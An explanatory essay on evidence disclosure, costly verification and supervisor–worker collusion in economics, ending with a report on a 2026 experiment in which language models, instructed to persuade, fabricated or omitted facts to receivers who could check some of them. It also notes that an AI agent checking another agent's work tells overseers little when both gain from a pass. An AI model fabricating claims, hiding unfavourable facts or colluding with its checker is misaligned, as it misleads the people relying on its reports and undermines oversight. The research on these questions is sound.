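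Under normality, the principal must prevent two kinds of cheating. A sender can leave out documents to pass for a type with a smaller file, so the rule must not give that sender a better outcome for the smaller file. A sender can also claim a type and then fail to produce that type's file. That failure exposes the lie, so the principal only needs a response bad enough to deter it.

When the sender can show just one item, the principal can gain by choosing the item at random. Suppose type 1 holds document A, type 2 holds document B and type 3 holds both. The principal wants to pay $1 to type 3 and nothing to the others, but it can look at only one document. If it paid anyone who showed A, type 1 would be paid too. In the rule that Ben-Porath and colleagues describe, the principal asks anyone who claims to be type 3 for A or B, each with probability one half. A sender who produces the requested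 document receives $1, and one who can't pays a $10 fine. Type 3 can always produce it. A type 1 or type 2 sender who made the claim would gain $1 half the time and lose $10 the other half, an average loss of $4.50. So only type 3 makes the claim, and the principal can infer from it that the sender has both documents.

With two documents, any fine above $1 would be enough. A longer list needs a larger fine, because a sender who lacks one document out of ten gets caught only one time in ten. A $10 fine is just enough to deter that sender, but it would not deter one who lacks one document out of twelve. Forgery also raises the required fine, since a forger needs to copy only the document the principal asks for. If copies pass half the time, the fine in the two-document case has to exceed $3. Ben-Porath and colleagues concede that large fines are unnatural in many settings.

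### One reference out of two

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies what a receiver can do without fining liars. In one example, a worker describes his record in two earlier jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one of his former bosses. The employer wants to hire him only if he did well in both jobs. The worst that can happen to a liar is rejection, so a worker who did well in only one job loses nothing by claiming he did well in both.

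No rule avoids this problem completely. Suppose one worker did well in both jobs, one only in the first and one only in the second. The employer makes a mistake if it turns the first worker away when he makes his case. But if it hires him on a good report about the first job, the second worker can make the same case and be hired by mistake. If the report is about the second job, the third worker can do the same. Under any rule, therefore, the chances of a mistake about these three workers add up to at least one. If all four combinations of good and bad records are equally likely, the employer makes a mistake 25% of the time whether it rejects everyone, always calls the first boss or tosses a coin to choose which boss to call.

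Tossing a coin does help in other cases. Suppose a worker has had three earlier jobs, each equally likely to have gone well or badly, and the employer wants someone with at least two that went well. If the worker names two jobs and the employer checks one of them at random, the employer makes a mistake 19% of the time, compared with 25% under the best rule that doesn't use chance. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that with two facts to check and finitely many types, the receiver never needs a randomizing device more complicated than a fair coin.

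Sometimes the receiver does best by letting the sender choose which evidence to show. Suppose a worker has two scores, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and deserves the job if they add up to at least 1, but the employer can check only one score. An employer who always checks the first score and hires if it is at least one half is wrong a quarter of the time. An employer who hires anyone able to show a score of at least two-thirds is wrong only a sixth of the time, and no rule does better.

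The employer doesn't have to bind itself to its rule. In the example with two jobs, suppose everyone who did well in at least one job claims to have done well in both. If the coin picks the first boss and that boss gives a good report, the candidate is equally likely to have done well or badly in the second job. The employer then does equally well by hiring or rejecting, so it has no reason to break its rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that whenever there are finitely many types, some optimal rule is credible in this way.

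### When a binding promise changes the outcome

Similar results hold for senders who choose which evidence to disclose. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017) compares a receiver who sets the sender's reward after seeing the evidence with one who fixes a schedule of rewards beforehand. Both receivers reach the same outcome under natural conditions on the evidence, provided that senders tell the whole truth when they have nothing to gain by hiding it. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* shows that this outcome also passes its test that no group of senders can gain by announcing a joint change of message.

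In 2019 Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman extended the result to several senders who compete for one thing, such as departments that want the one job a dean can fill. Each department may have evidence of how valuable the job would be there. With the even spread of values used earlier, suppose that history has evidence 50% of the time and physics 90% of the time. The dean should then value the job at 0.41 in history if history shows no evidence, and at 0.24 in physics if physics shows none. The dean's best rule favors history, which gets the job unless physics proves a value above 0.41. If physics does, the job goes to whichever department proves the higher value. The dean would do exactly this after seeing the evidence anyway, so promising to follow the rule adds nothing. History gets the job 55% of the time only because it is less likely to have evidence.

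Commitment does matter in an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues' survey. The sender's type is a number from 1 to 1,000, and type 1,000 is twice as likely as any other. Every type can prove what it is except type 1,000, which can prove nothing. The sender wants a high guess, and the receiver gets 1 for guessing exactly right and 0 otherwise. If the sender is silent, the receiver guesses 1,000 because that is the most likely type. Every type therefore stays silent, and the receiver guesses correctly about 0.2% of the time. If the receiver could commit to guessing 0 after silence, every type that has proof would show it, and the receiver would guess correctly 99.8% of the time.

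If the types are the same but the receiver wants its guess to be close, commitment gains it nothing. The harsh rule would still make 999 types reveal themselves, but the guess for type 1,000 would be off by 1,000. The receiver can do better by raising its guess after silence. The lowest types then stay silent too, but the errors in guessing them are small. Raising the guess keeps helping until it reaches about 61.8, with types 1 to 61 and type 1,000 silent. That guess equals the true average of the silent types, which is what a receiver without commitment would have chosen.

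According to the survey, the receiver gains nothing from commitment if, under the best rule, a sender who is indifferent between two replies can switch from one to the other without affecting the receiver's payoff. This general condition holds for every accept-or-reject decision in which no sender is indifferent about the answer. *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) shows that a weaker condition is enough when senders have finitely many strategies, namely that small changes to the best rule don't cause a sudden drop in what the receiver can get.

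Hancart also has an example where that condition fails, which we can read as being about licenses. A regulator can grant a firm a full license, a partial one or none. Some firms hold a record of past violations, which they can hide, and clean firms have no such record. For a firm with a record, a full license is worth 1, a partial one 0.7 and none 0. The regulator's payoffs, with numbers in the range that Hancart allows, are as follows:

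| License | Clean firm (40% of firms) | Firm with a record (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 | −1 |
| Partial | 4 | −0.1 |
| None | 2 | 1 |

If the regulator can't commit to a rule in advance, a firm that showed its record would get no license, so no firm shows one. The regulator's best option is then to give everyone a partial license, which earns it 1.54 on average. Suppose instead that it promises a partial license to any firm that shows a record, and gives each of the others a full license with probability 70% and no license otherwise. A firm with a record gets 0.7 on average whether or not it shows the record, so it is willing to show it, and the regulator's average rises to 1.58. To keep its promise, the regulator has to give partial licenses to firms it knows are violators and turn away 30% of the firms it knows are clean.

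Commitment may also be more useful with real people than the theory predicts. Osun and Ozbay, in another paper called *Evidence Games*, tested the equivalence in the laboratory and found that it failed. They explain that some people dislike lying enough to show bad evidence even when it lowers their reward, much like the "deception averse" senders in the experiment with the urns. A receiver who can commit can design its rewards with such people in mind. According to a summary of Osun and Ozbay's work, commitment in their experiment raised senders' rewards and made receivers' judgments more accurate.

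### Checks that find nothing

The employer could make only one phone call to a former boss to check the worker's claims, but the call was free and the worker couldn't prevent it. Robert Townsend began the study of checks that cost money in 1979, with a model that Glazer and Rubinstein describe. A principal insures someone whose wealth varies. Only the insured person knows how much she has, but the principal can pay to find out. The principal has little reason to check a report of a good year, since nobody would falsely report one to collect insurance. A report of a bad year has to carry some risk of a check, or everyone would report a bad year.

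Townsend's solution relies on payments between the two sides. In 2014 Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman studied a principal who can't use such payments, such as a dean who has one job to give and can punish a lying department only by refusing it the job. The departments have no documents, but the dean can spend resources to learn how much the job is really worth to any of them. *Information Design in Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) restates that, under every optimal rule in this setting, a department caught lying gets nothing, and if a check confirms a department's claim, that department is certain to get the job.

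The best rule again favors one candidate. Suppose there are two departments, each with a value equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and a check costs 0.08. The dean picks one department as the favorite, and the survey's formula gives a cutoff of 0.4. If the other department reports less than 0.4, the favorite gets the job without a check. Otherwise, the dean checks whichever department reports the higher value and gives it the job if the report is true.

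Neither department can gain by lying, whatever the other one does. When the other department is below the cutoff, the favorite's report makes no difference. When the other department is above it, any exaggeration that would win the favorite the job leads to a check. The other department can win only if it is checked. After subtracting the cost of checks, the dean gets 0.61 on average. She would get 0.59 if she always checked the higher report, and 0.5 if she never checked.

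Since nobody lies, the dean pays 0.08 in 60% of cases for checks that only confirm what she already believed. Once the reports are in, she would rather save the money. But if the departments expected her to skip the checks, they would both report the highest value, and she would be back to 0.5. Her promise to check therefore has to be binding, whereas her promises about how she will treat evidence the departments hold themselves do not. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) draws the same contrast for group decisions.

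A receiver that can't commit to a checking rule will still check if it thinks enough claims are false. If a check costs a tenth of what stopping a false claim saves, the threshold is one false claim in ten, so the receiver has to live with some lying. Glazer and Rubinstein mention that reputation can hold a receiver to its rule. Paying for checks in advance can also work, because a salaried auditor costs the same whether or not they check.

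### Tests that a liar can pass

A check may fail to expose a false claim. *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2025) studies a principal who hears a claim and then chooses a test, where the sender's chance of passing each test depends on their true type. The paper identifies when each type has one test that best screens out all the others, so that the principal can give that test to anyone who claims to be that type. For a seller who tests buyers' claims about what they would pay, the best rule changes smoothly with the quality of the tests. If the tests are useless, the seller does what it would have done without them, and if they are perfect, it can charge each buyer the full amount the product is worth to them.

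With imperfect tests, the receiver has to check more often or punish more severely. *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (2026) describes that trade-off for reports that the receiver can check exactly: the fewer checks there are, the bigger the threat must be. For illustration, suppose a false claim is worth $100 to the sender if the receiver accepts it, and admitting the truth is worth nothing. To deter the lie, the penalty for failing a test must be at least:

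| Share of claims tested | If liars always fail | If liars pass half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | $100 |
| 50% | $100 | $300 |
| 10% | $900 | $1,900 |
| 1% | $9,900 | $19,900 |

A receiver can save money by testing one claim in a hundred and threatening an enormous penalty, but honest senders can fail tests too. If they fail 10% of the time and liars fail half the time, an honest sender with a $100 claim expects to lose $20 through wrong rejections and penalties. This expected loss is the same in every row of the last column because a sender who fails a test loses both the $100 claim and the penalty, and that total doubles whenever the chance of a test halves. Only a better test reduces the expected loss. A sender who dislikes risk would still much prefer frequent tests with small penalties, even though the average loss is equal.

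### Who should choose what to check?

In a 2006 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein returned to the problem of checking one fact out of two, but let the sender choose which fact to reveal. They found that the receiver can do just as well as when it chooses the fact itself.

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) tested this with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. In each of 30 rounds, a sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and told the receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The receiver then saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. Senders always wanted acceptance, while receivers earned a point for accepting a hand that added up to at least 11 or rejecting one that added up to less. The receiver chose which card to see in half of the sessions, and the sender chose in the other half.

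In theory, the receiver should accept any hand with a 7 or higher and reject all others, which gives the right answer for 66 of the 81 possible hands, or 81%. Receivers did slightly worse. They were right 78% of the time when they chose the card and 77% when the sender chose it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Behavior in the two versions differed more than these results suggest. Senders who held bad hands admitted it less than 20% of the time. Typically, a sender with one high card reported it correctly and inflated the other. When senders chose which card to show, they showed the higher one 96% of the time. When receivers chose, they looked at the card with the higher claim only 65% of the time, as if auditing at random. They caught a false report in 30% of the cases where the sender had claimed a good hand, and then nearly always rejected the hand.

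Senders with a bad hand that included a high card therefore did better when they chose the card. Receivers accepted 68% of such hands when the sender chose and 44% when the receiver chose. Senders with only low cards did better when receivers chose, because receivers then accepted more hands based on a middling card that matched the claim.

Receivers could have done better by checking the card with the higher claim and accepting only if the claimed hand was good and that card was truly a 7 or more. Against the senders they actually met, this rule would have been right 85% of the time. The corresponding rule would have been right 82% of the time when senders chose the card. So choosing the card could have helped receivers, but these receivers didn't choose well enough to benefit.

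### Destroyed documents

Courts have a fixed rule that if a party has destroyed a document, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the document was unfavorable to that party. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs this for electronic records. It applies when a party should have kept records for a lawsuit but lost them because it didn't take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can restore or replace them. Since 2015, the court may presume that the records were unfavorable only if it finds that the party meant to deprive the other side of them. It may then even decide the lawsuit against that party. If the party was merely careless, the court can only repair the harm to the other side.

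The committee that drafted the 2015 version reasoned that records lost through carelessness might have helped either side. The same difficulty arises with Dye evidence, where a skeptical reader penalizes people who, through no fault of their own, have nothing to show. Requiring intent protects them, but it also protects a party that destroyed records on purpose and left no sign of it. The duty to preserve records also helps the court by making it harder for a party to claim that there was never anything to show.

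Jurors who were sure that a party had read a document and then shredded it would probably assume the worst about its contents without being instructed to. A court's power to decide the lawsuit against that party is a stronger deterrent, because the party can lose the whole case for destroying a document that would have done it only modest harm. This makes destroying the document a bad bet even if the court is unlikely to find out.

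Courts can also force a document into the open. In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018), a document that a party wants to hide comes out anyway with some probability, for example because the judge learns that it exists. In the earlier calculation, this chance of exposure would help people who have nothing to hide. Silence was worth 0.24 when evidence was available nine times out of ten. If half of the hidden documents come to light, the silent group contains fewer hiders, and silence is worth 0.30.

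Bull and Watson are mainly interested in the opposite kind of rule, under which the court refuses to consider relevant evidence. They imagine a man accused of robbing a store at 10:00 p.m. who has a video of himself at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The video is mildly favorable, since he could still have reached the store in time. But the jurors may also consider what sort of defendant would present it. An innocent man might withhold the video because he fears it will look like a prepared alibi, while a guilty man might present it because he expects it to impress the jury. If so, jurors who think that only innocent men present such videos will draw the wrong conclusion, even though nobody has forged anything and everyone has reasoned sensibly from their own expectations. Bull and Watson argue that a court worried about the worst case should exclude evidence when what jurors might infer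 from the decision to present it outweighs what the evidence itself shows.

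## Is a supervisor who could lie still worth having?

The dean and the employer did their own checking. Large organizations usually pay someone else to do it, such as a foreman who watches the workers or an auditor who reads the manager's books. That person sees things the principal can't, but may agree to keep quiet about them in return for a favor. Economists call such secret deals collusion.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) studies the problem in a hierarchy of principal, supervisor and worker. It draws on studies of French state bodies in which foremen mostly sided with their employees when reporting to their superiors. Cash bribes are risky because the principal can use them as proof of a deal, so favors are more common. Workers can reward a foreman by refraining from complaints or strikes. A defense contractor can hire an official it used to deal with and say it wanted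 his talent.

### Paying for proof

Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, sets out a simple version of Tirole's 1992 model. With numbers added, the principal wants one unit of a good worth 20 to it. Making the good costs the worker either 10 or 6, with even odds, and only the worker knows which. Without a supervisor, the principal does best to offer 10, which the worker accepts whatever his cost, and the principal keeps the other 10. If it offered 6, a high-cost worker would refuse, so the principal would keep 14 half the time, or 7 on average.

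A low-cost worker therefore makes a profit of 4, and the principal hires a supervisor to recover some of it. When the cost is low, the supervisor finds proof of it half the time, and the worker knows whether she has. When the cost is high, she finds nothing, so overall she has proof a quarter of the time. If she always showed it, the principal could pay 6 instead of 10 in those cases, and its average payment would fall from 10 to 9.

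But the worker loses 4 if the supervisor shows the proof, so he will pay her up to 4 to hide it. Suppose half of any bribe is wasted, because secret favors are a clumsy way to pay someone. The bribe is then worth at most 2 to her, and the principal can match it by paying her 2 for the proof. The principal now pays 8 in total when she has proof and 10 when she doesn't, which averages 9.5. She is worth having only because bribery is wasteful. If the whole bribe reached her, the principal would have to pay her 4, and she would save it nothing.

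### Inventing the proof

Now suppose the supervisor can claim to have proof of a low cost whether or not she has it. The same contract pays her 2 if she reports a low cost and the worker then produces, and nothing if she admits that she found nothing. She therefore always reports a low cost, and the principal always offers 6. High-cost workers refuse to produce, so the principal keeps 12 half the time and nothing otherwise.

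| Supervisor | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|
| Honest | 11 |
| Can hide proof but not invent it | 10.5 |
| None | 10 |
| Can invent proof, same contract | 6 |

A smaller reward doesn't solve the problem. Any reward for reporting low cost gives the supervisor a reason to invent such a report, but without a reward, the worker can bribe her cheaply. Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* quotes Tirole's 1986 conclusion that when the supervisor and worker collude, "soft information becomes useless".

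Even occasional forgery can make a supervisor a liability. Suppose a supervisor without genuine proof manages to forge it with probability φ. The principal's payoff is then 10.5 − 4.5φ, so it does better without her once the forgery rate exceeds one in nine. She adds only half a point when she cannot forge, while each false report about a high-cost worker loses the principal a project that would have earned it 10.

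### Two reports that must match

Baliga found a way to use this supervisor after all. The worker also knows whether she has found proof, so the principal can ask both of them. Each reports "low" or "nothing" without seeing the other's answer, and the principal pays as follows:

| Reports | Worker gets | Supervisor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both "low", and the worker produces | 6 | 2 |
| Both "nothing", and the worker produces | 10 | 0 |
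| Reports differ, or the worker doesn't produce | 0 | 0 |

If both tell the truth, the principal's average cost is again 9.5, as with hard evidence. A supervisor who has found nothing can no longer profit from falsely reporting "low", because the worker's report of "nothing" contradicts it and neither is paid.

The supervisor and the worker could still agree on a joint lie. Suppose she has found proof and they both say "nothing". He gains 4 and she loses 2, but he has to pay her 4 to make up her loss, which uses up his whole gain. Now suppose she has found nothing and they both say "low". She gains 2, but a low-cost worker loses 4, and so does a high-cost worker if he produces at a wage of 6. She can't compensate either of them. The scheme works because it pays her when they both say "low" and him when they both say "nothing", so any joint lie takes money from one of them.

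The principal might also be tempted to cheat. It pays nobody when the reports differ, so it could bribe one of the reporting parties to disagree. Baliga prevents this by making the principal forfeit a large sum whenever the reports differ.

Honest reporting is one equilibrium of this scheme, but Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, point out that Baliga shows only that such an equilibrium exists. With these numbers, there are others. If both always say "nothing", or both always say "low", neither can gain by changing their report alone. The principal pays 10 every time in the first case, and the principal's payoff is back at 6 in the second.

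Baliga's test for side deals rules out the equilibrium in which the supervisor and the worker both always say "low". When the supervisor has found nothing, a low-cost worker can pay her 2 so that they both switch to saying "nothing". She receives 1, which is more than the two-thirds she could expect from saying "low", since only a third of the workers she has no proof about have a low cost. But the test doesn't rule out the equilibrium in which both always say "nothing", because no joint change makes both of them better off. The supervisor would then be useless to the principal, although she and the worker could each safely tell the truth if they expected the other to.

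### When the pair wants to forge

*A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* (Chiou, 2017) traces Baliga's result to the kind of information the supervisor finds. The lie that benefits the supervisor and worker is hiding proof of a low cost, which they can do even with hard evidence. If they could also forge evidence, they could only add false claims of a low cost, which the worker doesn't want.

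Suppose instead that the supervisor can find proof of a high cost, and that the good is worth only 12 to the principal. Without her, the principal does best to offer 6 and go without the good when the cost is high, which earns it 3 on average. If she can prove the high cost for half of all high-cost workers, the principal can offer those workers 10 and keep 2, which raises its average to 3.5. With hard evidence, this costs nothing extra, because nobody gains by hiding proof of a high cost.

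With soft information, every low-cost worker wants the supervisor to claim that his cost is high. This would raise his wage by 4, so he could offer her a bribe worth 2. To outbid him, the principal would have to pay her 2 whenever a low-cost worker produces, or 1 on average. Her information is worth only half that average, so the principal does better without her. Asking the worker for a matching report wouldn't help, since he wants to tell the same lie.

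Baliga's supervisor finds either the truth or nothing. In Cont's model, she sometimes finds the wrong answer, and the principal also decides how much effort to ask for. These mistakes make soft information less valuable to the principal than hard evidence, which the supervisor can hide but not forge. A supervisor with soft information is still worth having if she is accurate enough and side payments are wasteful.

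### Evidence that the worker wants to show

In Baliga's model, the worker profits when proof is missing. Kessler (2000), in *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies*, studied a supervisor who watches how hard someone works, and found that collusion leaves the principal no worse off if the supervisor can conceal evidence but can't forge it.

Suppose working costs the worker 1, and the supervisor learns half the time whether he worked. The principal pays him 2 if the supervisor shows proof that he worked, and nothing otherwise. On average this just covers his effort. If he shirks, no genuine document will earn him anything, so she has none he would pay her to show. She could threaten to hide proof that he did work, but Angelucci and Russo note that a tiny payment to her for showing such proof removes that threat.

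The principal avoids bribery here by paying for good evidence rather than for the absence of bad evidence. Kessler concludes that monitoring what people do is better than auditing what they privately know. But the contract depends on proof being hard to fake. If the supervisor and a shirking worker could forge proof that he worked, they could share the 2.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) studies an auditor and a manager who can collude against shareholders. Cont describes the evidence in this model as forgeable with the manager's help. Heavy penalties can make up for infrequent checks when the checker is honest, but here a manager who faces a larger penalty will offer a larger bribe. For example, if a bad report costs the manager 100 and half of any bribe goes to waste, shareholders must pay the auditor 50 for filing it. If the penalty rises to 1,000, they must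 pay 500. Kofman and Lawarree therefore find that maximum deterrence is not desirable, although auditors are useful only if the manager has a lot to lose and the auditors' information is good. They also consider external auditors, who cost money but don't collude.

### Bribery and extortion

The worker takes part willingly in most of these deals. *Bribery vs. extortion* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun, 2008), a draft of a paper published in 2010, also considers deals he would rather avoid. In bribery, the supervisor takes money for a false report that helps the worker. In extortion, she takes money by threatening a false report that hurts him. If he refuses to pay and she files the report anyway, she has framed him.

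Rewards that discourage bribery can encourage extortion. An officer who earns a bonus for each driver caught running a red light has less reason to take a bribe from a guilty driver, but more reason to accuse an innocent one.

In the model, a worker who shirks always fails, while one who works sometimes succeeds. The principal sends the supervisor only after a failure, and the supervisor finds proof that the worker worked, proof that he shirked, or nothing. She can hide what she finds, but she can forge evidence only with the worker's help, just as a police officer can swap a tainted blood sample for a clean one if the driver cooperates.

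If the supervisor and worker couldn't forge evidence, the principal could pay the worker for a success or for proof that he had worked, as Kessler's result suggests. A supervisor who found nothing would have to say so, and the principal wouldn't need to pay her for doing so. She couldn't credibly threaten to hide proof of good work, because hiding it wouldn't earn her anything.

Once the pair can forge evidence, a supervisor who has found nothing can help the worker fake proof that he worked, and take a share of his pay. The principal could stop this by paying her the same amount for admitting that she found nothing. But that payment creates a reason for her to hide genuine proof that he worked, so she can extort money from him by threatening to hide it. Paying her more for showing proof of good work doesn't help, because it gives the pair a reason to forge that proof again.

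To stop both bribery and extortion, the principal has to pay the worker as much when the supervisor finds nothing as when she proves that he worked. The principal then loses much of the benefit of having a supervisor. Khalil and colleagues show that the principal usually does better to tolerate some bribery.

For illustration, suppose that a worker who works succeeds half the time, and that the supervisor learns the truth about 80% of failures. His effort costs him one unit of satisfaction, and a wage gives him satisfaction equal to its square root. When the two bargain over a bribe, they have equal bargaining power. The principal's average cost of getting him to work is then:

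| Situation | Principal's average cost |
|---|---|
| Honest supervisor | 1.11 |
| The pair can forge, but she can't extort | 1.22 |
| The pair can forge and she can extort; the principal tolerates bribery | 1.36 |
| The pair can forge and she can extort; the principal stops both | 1.47 |
| No supervisor | 2.00 |

The fourth arrangement costs more than the third because workers who shirk pay bribes more often. A shirker always fails, so 20% of the time he faces a supervisor who has found nothing. A worker who makes an effort faces one only 10% of the time, because he doesn't always fail. In both cases, the worker and the supervisor forge the proof, and she takes two-thirds of his wage. These bribes act as a partial penalty for shirking, which the principal couldn't impose directly without making extortion profitable.

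Extortion has the opposite effect because it takes money from a worker who did what the principal wanted. Khalil and colleagues prove that any contract that allows extortion and still gets the worker to work costs more than one that prevents both extortion and bribery. They also suggest letting the worker appeal to someone honest. This works against extortion because the victim has a reason to complain, but hardly against bribery because both parties prefer to keep quiet. If appealing were easy, the cost in the example would fall to 1.22.

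According to Khalil and colleagues, extortion doesn't raise the principal's costs in Baliga's scheme because a worker who faces it can quit. Low-cost workers can still suffer, though. A low-cost worker who expects to keep 4 because the supervisor has found nothing is an obvious target. The supervisor earns nothing by reporting honestly, so she loses nothing by threatening to say "low".

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, agree that bribery, extortion and framing all weaken deterrence, but they recommend the highest penalties for bribery and framing and none for extortion. They assume that honest outside enforcers can detect corruption, whereas Khalil and colleagues show what happens without such enforcers.

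### Deals made before the work starts

Angelucci and Russo consider a supervisor who can report anything, with or without the worker's help. They find that her reports are useless if she and the worker make side deals only after he has finished. His effort can't change by then, so the two of them choose whichever reports bring them the most money, and those reports are the same whatever she saw. The principal can learn as much from the project's success or failure, which everyone can see.

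The supervisor's reports become useful if she and the worker can also make a deal before he starts. The principal promises both of them money if the project succeeds, so the supervisor now wants the worker to work hard. He won't if he expects her to take his pay afterwards, so she benefits from promising not to. This works only if she can bind herself to the promise.

Suppose effort costs the worker 1, and the project succeeds 75% of the time if he works and 25% if he doesn't. The supervisor learns half the time whether he worked, and half of any secret payment is wasted. To get him to work, the principal has to pay 1.5 on average without a supervisor and 1 with an honest one. By Angelucci and Russo's formulas, the principal pays 1.35 on average with a supervisor who can lie but can make a deal beforehand. When the project succeeds, the worker gets 1.6 and the supervisor gets 0.2, unless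 she reports that he shirked.

The date of her appointment therefore matters. An auditor who arrives after the work is done is as useful as a monitor who is there from the start if the evidence is hard, but only the monitor is worth having if the information is soft. Tirole warned that long relationships make collusion easier, and gave consultants and civil servants who move between posts as examples of people with less time to form them. Angelucci and Russo's result gives a reason to accept some of that risk, since a supervisor who arrives only at the end can't promise the worker anything that would affect his effort.

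Their result about late deals seems to conflict with Baliga's, where soft reports are useful even though all deals come after the worker knows his cost. One model concerns effort and the other cost, but they also make different assumptions about what people do when they are indifferent. Baliga's supervisor earns nothing when she has found nothing, whatever she reports, and in the equilibrium he describes she tells the truth. Angelucci and Russo assume that reports don't depend on facts that no longer affect anyone's payoff, and that if negotiations break down, the worker gets the worst outcome he could reasonably expect. Some senders in the urn experiment told the truth even when it cost them money, so it is plausible that people are honest when they gain nothing by lying. A principal who relies on this honesty still needs the supervisor and the worker to expect it of each other.

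### The records at Milo

The sociologist Melville Dalton saw many of these problems in a factory where he worked, which he calls the Milo Fractionating Plant in *Men Who Manage* (1959; reissued in 2013). As Baliga recounts, managers there knew that their careers depended on their cost records. Management praised the heads of departments with low costs and shamed the others, and Dalton found "ingenious distortions of records" that brought the figures closer to the ideal. In other cases, staff exaggerated costs by inventing employees or overstating the price of equipment. Tirole's supervisor with hard evidence could have hidden a true figure but couldn't have produced false ones like these.

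Scientific measurements were no more reliable. The solution in one series of vats was about three times too strong and ten degrees too hot, and it flowed twice as fast as expected. The chemists took samples at regular times every day, but their records showed that everything met the laboratory's ideal.

Head office also tried to control the purchase of spare parts. According to *Un caso de presión en mantenimiento*, a Spanish teaching summary of Dalton's account, head office asked for a list of parts costing $500 or more and created two posts at the plant to run the new system. It let the plant's managers suggest candidates, and they recommended two men whom their colleagues considered mediocre. When head office sent people to make surprise inspections, the two men made sure the storeroom staff knew in advance. The inspectors' counts then roughly matched the lists the plant had sent. Managers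 who had been fighting one another over maintenance now cooperated against head office.

Like Baliga's principal, head office had two records that agreed, but in Baliga's scheme a false match costs either the supervisor or the worker money. At Milo, everyone who helped the records match benefited from it, so head office learned little from the second record that it couldn't have learned from the first. The same would be true if one AI agent checked another's work and both gained when it passed. According to the summary, the reports were inaccurate but still good enough for planning.

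Some inspectors avoided having anything to hide or forge. Cont quotes Dalton's observation that safety and health inspectors usually telephoned before a visit so that they wouldn't see unsafe conditions they would feel obliged to report. They could then truthfully say they had found nothing. A payment for each proven violation, like the 2 that Tirole's supervisor earns for her proof, would have given them a reason to arrive unannounced, but also a reason to invent violations if they could.

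## What do AI agents do when they can hide or make up evidence?

Unlike the managers and chemists at Milo, an AI agent has no career to protect, but its instructions or training can still give it a goal that an accurate report would set back. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested what language models do in that position. They built a game called MixTalk, in which one model is the sender and another is the receiver. The receiver can check some of the sender's claims, at a cost, and must decide whether to believe the rest.

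### Five models and a limited budget for checking

In MixTalk, the sender knows 12 or 24 facts, each scored from 0 to 4. Each game frames the facts as details of a job application, a medical insurance claim or a used-car listing. In the hiring story, the receiver can check the score on a coding test but not teamwork. The sender states as many facts as it likes, truthfully or not, and adds a short statement written in character. The receiver may then check between two and eight facts, depending on the version. Finally, it estimates the scores of all the facts, including any that the sender left out.

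Senders want accurate estimates of some facts and high estimates of others. They pay for each fact they state, and receivers pay for each check. Some checks are unreliable. If a reliable one exposes even one false claim, the sender's persuasion score drops to zero and the receiver gets full marks for accuracy.

Three stories, two sizes and five sets of rules for each size make 30 variants. Five models played both roles, with 90 episodes for each pairing in each size. Senders had instructions to persuade and to maximize their own score, so the results don't measure how often the models would deceive anyone unprompted.

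Mahmud and colleagues scored how much each sender left out and how far its claims were from the truth, weighting each fact by its importance. In the smaller games, the senders scored as follows:

| Sender | Omitted | False on checkable facts | False on uncheckable facts | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
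| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

Lying about a checkable fact seems to lose the sender more points than it gains on average. In these games the receiver can check two to four of the six checkable facts. If it uses all its checks, picks facts at random, and every check is reliable, it catches a single false claim at least a third of the time. A caught lie loses the sender about half a point, so even at the minimum catch rate the average loss is about 0.17. A fact of average importance makes up a twelfth of the score, so lying about it can gain at most about 0.08. Four of the five models told such lies anyway, perhaps because real receivers checked less and some checks were unreliable. Kimi did best in the small games, but in the large ones receivers caught its false claims more often, and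 Grok overtook it.

GPT-4.1-mini stated no falsehoods and still earned 0.47. It did much worse as a receiver, with an average score below zero. Its estimates were nearly as accurate as the other models', but it spent more than twice as much on checks as any of them.

Good senders were often poor receivers, and vice versa. People showed a similar gap in the laboratory, where those who had hidden low numbers themselves still misread others' silence. Receivers can improve, though. After Mahmud and colleagues gave Grok figures on how often the most successful receivers had checked each claim, its checking costs in the large games fell by 19% and its score rose by 6.5%, with no loss of accuracy.

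### The same pair in three games

To test the effect of checking, Mahmud and colleagues had Grok play the sender and GPT-5-mini the receiver under three sets of rules. The first was the ordinary game. In the second, the receiver couldn't check anything and the sender could state facts for free. In the third, the receiver saw the true value of any fact the sender chose to state, so the sender could hide facts but not falsify them.

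When the receiver couldn't check anything, Grok's false claims about both kinds of facts rose sharply. In the third game, where stated facts were always true, Grok mostly stopped fabricating and left out unfavorable facts instead. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate in that game, less accurate in the ordinary one and least accurate when it couldn't check anything.

The theory predicts this order. Some of it follows from the rules, since a receiver that sees true values will estimate those facts well. The second game also changed two things at once. Free claims encourage a sender to state more facts, and the fabrication score adds up over every stated fact, so part of the rise may come from Grok stating more facts. The comparison used only one pair of models, and newer ones have since replaced them. It is good evidence that a language model can switch from forging to hiding when the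 rules change, but it gives no reliable estimate of how much a typical model would forge or hide.

### How receivers filled the gaps

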